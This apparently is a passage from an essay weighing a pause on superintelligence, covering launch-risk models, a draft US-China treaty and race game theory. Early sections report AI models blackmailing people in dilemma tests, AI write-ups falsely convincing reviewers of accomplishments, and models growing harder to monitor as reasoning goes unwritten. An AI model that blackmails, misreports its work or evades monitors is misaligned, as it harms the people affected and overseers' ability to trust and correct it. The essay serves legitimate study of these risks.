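| Good advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice training is the most encouraging result because it was so unlike the test. In training, the model only talked to a user who faced a dilemma, while in the test it faced one itself and could act on its own. In other experiments, the researchers trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants its models to follow, along with stories about AIs behaving well. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories were related to blackmail. The benefits of such documents also lasted through later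 rounds of training.

Training models on dilemmas similar to those in the test reduced misbehavior in the test but not in separate, broader audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can hide misalignment without doing much to reduce it. They worked mainly with small and mid-sized models and don't know whether the better methods will keep working as AI becomes more capable.

A drop from 22% to 1% on one test doesn't imply a similar drop in the launch risk. Suppose the launch risk is 20%, and a tenth of it comes from failures that this training can fix. Removing 95% of those failures would lower the launch risk only to about 18%. Nobody knows whether the true share is a tenth, a half or almost nothing, so even a very successful experiment can't establish the rate used in Bostrom's model.

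Related methods have had mixed results. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing how the models should behave, then gave them ordinary alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the documents. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that a model trained on documents about aligned AI did about as well in realistic chats and tasks as one trained on documents about misaligned AI.

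In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes on behalf of another Anthropic team that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape the character of Claude, the company's AI, often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training carries over to new situations and some does not. Safety research is making progress, but developers often learn only afterwards which methods worked broadly.

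Even broad success in aligning today's models might not lower the launch risk much. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, November 2025), Hubinger judged most current models to be "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

### Whether people can still see what AI is doing

Researchers need to know whether their safety work has succeeded, and this is becoming harder to tell. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracks the properties that allow a monitor, often another AI, to catch an agent doing something undesirable. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before companies release them. AISI's accompanying summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), states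 that "alignment is not solved" and that oversight therefore matters more than ever.

One concern is that monitors often rely on the reasoning models write down as they work. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In response, Anthropic's interpretability team is developing ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

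Bostrom's models assume that the risk from launching superintelligence never rises during a delay. The risk could rise for a while if people were losing their ability to oversee AI faster than they were learning to align it. More capable models cause this problem, so the effect of a delay would depend on whether companies kept training them. A pause in training could let researchers catch up with existing models, but if companies postponed only the launch, oversight might keep getting worse.

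### How fast capabilities are improving

Safety researchers have less time to prepare if AI's capabilities improve faster. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate, which uses an index that combines many tests of ability. Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

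The estimate falls to 1.4 if it includes models from other developers, and other ways of analyzing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. Outsiders also cannot check all the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

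Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Such extrapolations are fragile because a bottleneck could appear at any point. But even the present pace matters if safety research has not also sped up.

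Suppose the launch risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, and superintelligence is four years away at the old pace. The risk at launch would be about 33%. If capabilities improve twice as fast but safety research does not, the launch comes after two years, at a risk of about 41%. If AI also doubles the speed of safety research, the launch still comes after two years, but the risk is again about 33%.

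AI probably helps less with safety research than with improving capabilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on tasks that matter for AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train AI to write code or do mathematics by having a computer check the answers, but nobody has an automatic check for whether a plan to align superintelligence would work.

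More time could also produce only the appearance of progress. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AIs whose write-ups convinced reviewers that the AIs had accomplished something when they had not. If this happened in safety research, people might believe the launch risk had fallen to 5% when it was still 20%.

On the other hand, AI already does useful safety work. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write the dilemmas for their advice training, answer them, and revise the answers to fit Anthropic's principles. Leaving out the revision raised the rate of misbehavior from about 1% to 19%. More help of this kind could make waiting more attractive, because each year of delay would achieve more. In Bostrom's basic model, if safety research goes twice as fast, so that risk falls by 19% a year instead of 10%, the best wait at an initial risk of 20% lengthens from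 8.1 months to about 3.1 years.

### Delaying early or late

A late pause lets researchers study the system they plan to launch. The 2022 paper on timelines argues that alignment research becomes more relevant as superintelligence gets closer, since experiments on the wrong kind of AI may be wasted. Anthropic's work on blackmail is a small example. Unlike a theorist in 2015, its researchers had a specific model to examine, so they could form theories about the failure, test them and change how they trained later models.

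Bostrom's phased model relies heavily on this advantage. Its rates of safety progress, which start at 70% a year and end at 2%, are assumptions, and nobody could measure them before the finished system exists. The recommended pause of 1.3 years lowers a 20% risk to 10.5% at those rates. If progress were a steady 10% a year, the same pause would lower the risk only to 17.4%, and at 2% a year to 19.5%. By the earlier count of lives, a pause of that length is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least about 0.8 percentage points, which it would easily do at 10% a year but not at 2%.

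*Returning to ARC*, a post about the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical alignment work, gives a reason to fear the lower figure. Even people optimistic about monitoring and controlling AI usually expect their methods to fail eventually, once humans can no longer recognize malicious behavior even when someone points it out. The post suggests that many methods could fail at around the same time, before AI is broadly superhuman, so a late pause might begin just as researchers' tools stop working.

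It might also begin after the danger has started. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their systems, and that progress has outpaced several practices for managing those risks.

An early delay would avoid some of these problems, because researchers could work with AI that was less able to do serious harm. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. More time at this level of risk would help research that takes years to produce results. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on the long-term goal of fully understanding neural networks. Over the past year it has shifted toward work that could help within about 18 months, partly because the company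 needs to investigate misbehavior now. An early delay could allow time for both kinds of research, and would give governments time to set standards and train inspectors.

Early research may solve the wrong problems, and it would have less help from AI than later research. Theoretical work that ends in a proof may be an exception to the second drawback, since computers can check proofs.

A late pause could therefore achieve more per month, but only if researchers can still understand the finished system, trust AI help and contain the system while they study it. An early delay depends less on those conditions but would probably lower the risk more slowly. People who expect today's methods to keep working have good reason to save most of the delay for the end, while those who expect the methods to fail together have more reason to want time for theory now.

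### Whether a pause would store up danger

Opponents of an early pause often object that it would create an overhang, meaning a stock of unused computing power and better algorithms. Suppose governments stop companies from training more powerful models for five years, while companies keep buying chips and researchers keep finding more efficient methods. If this doubles the available effective computing power each year, the first model trained after the pause could use 32 times as much as the last one before it. Without the pause, developers would have reached that level in five steps, with a chance to find new problems at each one.

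The usual reply is that a pause can cover chips and algorithms too. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, for example, would restrict some AI research as well as large training runs, though limits on research are harder to enforce than limits on data centers. Governments could also end the pause gradually. If they let the computing power for the largest models double only every six months, developers would take two and a half years to use up a 32-fold overhang.

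The overhang objection is hard to reconcile with wolajacy's fear that a pause would scare away investors, though both could be partly right. If a pause caused a long slump in AI investment, companies would buy far fewer chips, and the pause would be unlikely to end with a huge stockpile of new computing power.

An overhang could still cancel the benefits of waiting. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, a five-year pause lowers a 20% launch risk to 11.8%, and the overhang would have to make the launch about 1.7 times as dangerous to cancel that gain. If safety work cuts the risk by only 1% a year, an overhang that made the launch about 5% more dangerous would cancel it. The objection is therefore most serious for people who expect slow safety progress. It is also weaker against short pauses, because 1.3 years of the same growth would increase effective computing power only about 2.5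 times.

### Whether safety work makes the eventual failure worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that safety work itself could be harmful. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. Giving her the chalk would be irresponsible, because a fall from four feet might break a few bones and a fall from higher up could kill her. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

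1. AI will fail at some point. A failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the results to be.
3. Safety work makes AI more powerful by the time it first fails.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.
5. So we should not do safety work.

The three philosophers present this as a puzzle and ask which premise the reader would give up. They don't extend the puzzle to ordinary precautions such as airplane maintenance checklists, because a checklist does not obviously make airplanes more dangerous over time.

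Whether failure is certain depends on how quickly safety improves. If the chance of failure stayed at 10% a year, failure would be about 88% likely within 20 years. If it started at 10% and halved every year, the total chance of failure would never rise above about 19%, however long people waited. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne doubt that safety could keep improving like this, because it relies on fallible people and equipment, and each further step toward perfection is harder. AI could help with safety, but it would also become better at causing harm, and even a brief lapse might be disastrous. These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they do not make failure certain. Safety also might not need to keep improving forever if a successful launch ended most of the danger.

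The second premise weakens once AI can kill everyone, just as a climber who is already high enough to die gains nothing by falling sooner. The philosophers accept in a footnote that if there is a maximum amount of damage, their argument applies only until AI can cause it. They add that there may be no maximum, because an AI could enslave and torture people instead of killing them. But if extinction is the worst realistic outcome, postponing it gives billions of people more years of life.

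The third premise concerns only the first failure. Unlike a climber with a broken leg, who stops climbing, AI companies might continue after a disaster. The attack by OpenAI's agents in July did not stop development, though it killed nobody and so does not show how the world would react to 10,000 deaths. An early, small disaster would not protect anyone from a larger one if companies carried on after it.

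The argument can still work if an early disaster would make people much more careful. Suppose that AI without safety work has a 50% chance of causing an accident that kills a million people, and that governments would respond to the accident so strongly that the later launch risk would fall from 20% to 10%. Safety work that cuts the chance of the accident to 10% saves an expected 400,000 lives. But it also makes the strong response less likely, so the average launch risk rises from 15% to 19%, an expected loss of about 330 million lives. The safety work would be worthwhile only if it also directly lowered the launch risk by more than about a fifth.

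The kind of safety work matters. If developers train a model on dilemmas close to a test, the model passes and they go ahead, but the underlying problem remains. Training that carries over to new situations could make failure itself less likely.

Even someone who accepted all four premises would have no reason to hurry. If the climber is sure to fall and higher falls are worse, she should stop climbing at four feet. For AI, that would mean halting development.

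## Whether development can be stopped or slowed

AI has many developers in several countries, and if only some stop, the others may take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. A lasting halt would therefore need nearly every country to take part, and each would want proof that the others were not cheating.

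### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues have drafted such an agreement, borrowing heavily from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The US and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries, and a technical body would do the daily work.

The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations developers may use to train a model. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

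| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve the training |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The ban would start slightly below the amount of computation used to train strong models from 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Companies could keep running the models they already had, but could use no more than 10^23 operations to train them further.

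Governments could check compliance with these limits because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialized chips. Within 120 days, every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Scher and colleagues think governments could probably find hidden data centers with 10,000 chips, but are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, which is made easier by the fact that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced AI processors.

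Limiting computing power would not be enough, because better methods cut the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without permission. The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods for general-purpose AI and into more efficient AI chips, while allowing work on specific applications such as drug discovery. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and offer asylum to whistleblowers. The top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, so governments could plausibly watch many of them, but a few people with a new idea and ordinary computers would be much harder to notice.

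If a country suspected a secret project, it could request an inspection, and the host would have to give access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so either the US or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, a practice the draft encourages.

A country accused of breaking the rules would have five days to explain itself. The Council could then demand closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force, even in a country that had never signed. The draft forbids members from using such action as a pretext for taking territory or overthrowing a government.

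These threats might deter a small country, but they are less credible against the US and China, the two countries that matter most. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think either might do so if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly, but by then it could be too late.

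Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would sacrifice some benefits of AI, give up America's lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They also accept that governments are not ready to sign it, and propose starting with smaller steps that build trust, such as sharing information.

The draft's biggest problem may be that it is already out of date. It mainly restricts training, on the assumption that the models of August 2025 could do little to help build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warned that if AI became able to automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control what existing models did, which would require more intrusive monitoring. METR guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, which suggests that this point is close or has already passed. A treaty signed now would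 probably have to be stricter than this draft.

### Whether rivals would race anyway

Critics of a pause say that no country would stick to it, because each would do better by racing. Pethokoukis argued in October 2025 that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel and colleagues test the critics' general claim with a simple game-theory model. Two of the seven are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, but the group publishes its formulas, so anyone can check the results.

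In the game, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that gets superintelligence first and keeps control of it scores 1. The other state scores 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. *W* ranges from 0, if the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, if the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control of its superintelligence, both states score −*C*, where *C* is the severity of the catastrophe. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, and one that paused has none.

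Racing makes a state faster. How much this helps depends on *σ*, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. For two equally capable states, the formulas simplify to:

Pause if the rival pauses: *C* ≥ (*W* ÷ 0.3) × (1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*)) − 1

Pause even if the rival races: *C* ≥ (0.85 × *W* ÷ 0.3) × (e^(0.15/*σ*) − 1) − 1

Suppose the winner takes everything and *σ* is 0.1. A state that races against a pausing rival then wins 82% of the time, compared with 50% if both pause. Pausing is the best reply to a pausing rival if *C* is at least 1.59, and the best reply to a racing rival if *C* is at least 8.86. The table gives one state's average score at three values of *C*.

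| Cost of catastrophe | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When the cost is 1, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption, and critics of a pause have this world in mind. In the Trust world, where the cost is 3, each state wants to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races, so the outcome depends on whether they believe each other. In the Safe Harmony world, where the cost is 10, pausing is always best.

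The fourth world, Subversion, arises only when one state is clearly ahead. Suppose the cost is still 3, but the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice. The leader should pause even if its rival races. The rival should race, because doing so while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. An agreement between unequal powers may therefore have to offer the weaker one something in return for pausing.

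Smaller stakes make a pause easier. If the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, the two thresholds fall to 0.81 and 5.9. A promise to share the benefits of superintelligence could reduce the winner's advantage, if rivals believed it.

A cost of 1.59 is low for a catastrophe that could kill everyone, since it means the gap between losing the race and catastrophe is only about 1.6 times the gap between winning and losing. Many people would choose a far higher number. But a government that considers defeat as bad as extinction has a cost of 0, so its best choice against an equally matched rival is to race. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might reason this way, as in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". A government that thought racing carried no real danger would also race, however terrible it thought a catastrophe would be.

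The game's assumptions favor pausing in some ways. A state that pauses can still win, and if it does, its superintelligence is assumed to be perfectly safe, so "pausing" here is closer to careful development than to a ban. If careful development still carried a 5% risk, the first threshold would rise to about 2. The game also leaves out people who die while waiting, and each state chooses only once. Roussel and colleagues conclude that a pause can be in a state's interest, but they do not conclude that it is today, and they think competition still dominates.

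If China would race regardless of what the US did, only the second threshold would matter, and the case for an American pause would be much weaker. Rendall and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the game, doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy and looser controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and no obvious sign in China's public statements or actions that it is trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which may benefit if the government fears China. The US has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on advanced chip sales to China.

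This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. A secret project would not show up in public behavior. Roussel and colleagues also mention that in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan to work toward superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. China's government may also change course, and Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could push China into one.

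They argue that such a race would be dangerous even for the country that expected to win. That country might lose, or the race might cause a war, because states would hand more military decisions to AI, misjudge each other's strength and fear a sudden shift in power. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, where tensions are already high. The leading country might also cut corners on safety and lose control of its superintelligence.

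Aschenbrenner responds to the last danger by arguing that a country with a large lead could devote part of it to safety, then use its strength to set up international rules. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not attack first and would later accept American terms. It also assumes that the US government would use its lead for safety, although the Trump administration has shown little interest in alignment. These objections to relying on a race are strong, but they do not show that falling behind would be safe.

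Rendall and colleagues are also less hopeful than Scher and colleagues about a ban. They expect that better methods will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They put more hope in joint safety research, and in each country giving away whatever it learns about alignment, since nobody benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the US shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Shared research would make launching a superintelligence safer without requiring countries to trust each other to stop, but it would do little to delay the launch.

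### How a pause could backfire

Even a pause that governments could agree on might do harm. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways it could, besides delaying the benefits of superintelligence and building up an overhang.

Even under a treaty against building superintelligence, development might continue in secret or move to countries that care less about safety. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues includes chip tracking, inspections and whistleblower rules to prevent this. They also hope that people inside a secret project would fear superintelligence enough to report it. But they admit the treaty could fail. Leaders might have to either accept the risk that a secret project succeeds or take the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

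If a pause exempted national security, work might move from companies to the armed forces, which would face less public scrutiny and be more interested in weapons. The draft treaty has no such general exemption, and Bostrom accepts that a worldwide ban with good inspections might avoid the problem. But the draft allows less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites, where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project.

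Enforcing a pause would also require strong powers of surveillance and punishment, which could help create a totalitarian state. Scher and colleagues reply that the current path is more dangerous, because a successful superintelligence might put unrivaled power in the hands of one to ten people. They would limit the authorities' powers to a narrow purpose and have several countries share control. This is a good reply if the alternative is a private launch with little oversight. But under the draft, the US and China would mostly check each other, and nobody else could overrule them both. If the ban on research failed and ordinary computers became powerful enough to train dangerous AI, governments would have to monitor those too, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

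Warnings might lose credibility. If a pause came too early, people might decide that it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. If governments ignored calls for a pause and nothing terrible happened, people might stop listening to the advocates. Scher and colleagues do not discuss this loss of trust, but they would still stop early because nobody can tell which training run will produce a dangerous model. Waiting for the ideal moment could mean missing it. Advocates can also correctly say that a 10% risk usually passes without disaster, just as most people who skip their seat belts get home safely. The public may not be persuaded, especially if the advocates had said that catastrophe was nearly certain.

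A temporary pause could also become permanent. Bostrom thinks this is more likely if the pause comes from a broad political movement against AI than from a technical decision by officials. Scher and colleagues answer that the restrictions in their proposed treaty would end once the danger had passed, and they suggest conditions such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems. But the US and China would both have to agree to lift the restrictions, so either could keep them in place. Leaving the treaty would not free a country to build superintelligence, because members could still use force against it.

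How much the risk of a permanent pause matters depends on what the pause would achieve. Suppose launching superintelligence now carries a 50% risk of extinction, and that risk falls by 10% a year. In Bostrom's basic model, waiting 9.4 years is then best for people now alive, but if the pause had more than about a 24% chance of becoming permanent, launching immediately would be better for them. If the initial risk is 20%, they gain so little from waiting that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of permanence would cancel the gain. People who want to maximize humanity's chance of survival gain far more from waiting, so they can accept a higher chance that the pause never ends.

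Shorter agreements would reduce this danger. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were nearly tied as they approached superintelligence, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centers were idle. This would require a much smaller oversight system than a treaty lasting decades, though governments would still have to prepare the inspections in advance.

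Campaigning for a pause can backfire even if no pause follows. Bostrom warns that AI companies might unite against their critics, play down the risks and sideline safety researchers. The social media campaign against AI safety that Johnston described in September fits this prediction, although companies have other reasons to oppose regulation. But Bostrom also notes that a failed call for a pause might lead to more money for safety research, as a more acceptable alternative.

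### Laws, diplomacy and public opinion in late 2026

The most ambitious American proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on September 23, 2026. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that it would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy such systems. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

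The bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second part is close to the definition in the draft treaty. The first part could cause trouble because AI already exceeds people at many mental tasks, so a court would have to decide how many were enough.

Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree on much milder rules. If it did pass, it would bind only the United States. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company could then reach the American level in about six months,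 unless China also stopped.

The heads of the main laboratories want something weaker than a ban. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI also wanted more government oversight. Technology executives were urging the United Nations to act when Sanders announced the bill, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). President Trump has resisted such calls. In November, Amodei proposed legislation, which Trump's adviser David Sacks called "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

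Regulatory capture means that companies shape the rules to suit themselves, for example by supporting safety requirements that smaller competitors cannot afford. Sacks has a point, since a large laboratory could meet Amodei's requirements for testing and inspections more easily than a new one. This is a reason to write the rules carefully and have someone other than the companies draft them, but it does not show that the danger is small. The objection is also weak against Sanders's bill, which would stop the largest laboratories first.

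The draft treaty cannot work without both China and the United States. Rendall and colleagues suggest bringing more Chinese experts into existing international discussions of AI safety as a first step. This is a much smaller step than having American inspectors approve training runs in Chinese data centers, but it could help two governments that would each pause if they trusted the other.

Roussel and colleagues think leaders increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a pause more likely. They cite the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed. Most of this happened before Trump returned to office, so it is weak evidence about the American government now.

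Roussel and colleagues' evidence on public opinion is more encouraging for supporters of a pause. They summarize a Future of Life Institute poll, published in October 2025, as finding that 64% of Americans thought superintelligence "should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable". They say a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023 supports this, but the result they give is that 61% of Americans believed AI poses risks to humanity, which doesn't show whether those people wanted development delayed. In a YouGov poll from April 2023, 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and about 60% supported a six-month pause.

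These figures suggest that a conditional prohibition would be popular in the US, even among people who do not expect extinction. They are much weaker evidence of support for a permanent ban like Sanders's. Someone who wants superintelligence to wait until it is safe might still reject a halt that lasted for decades, or one that let Chinese inspectors into American data centers.
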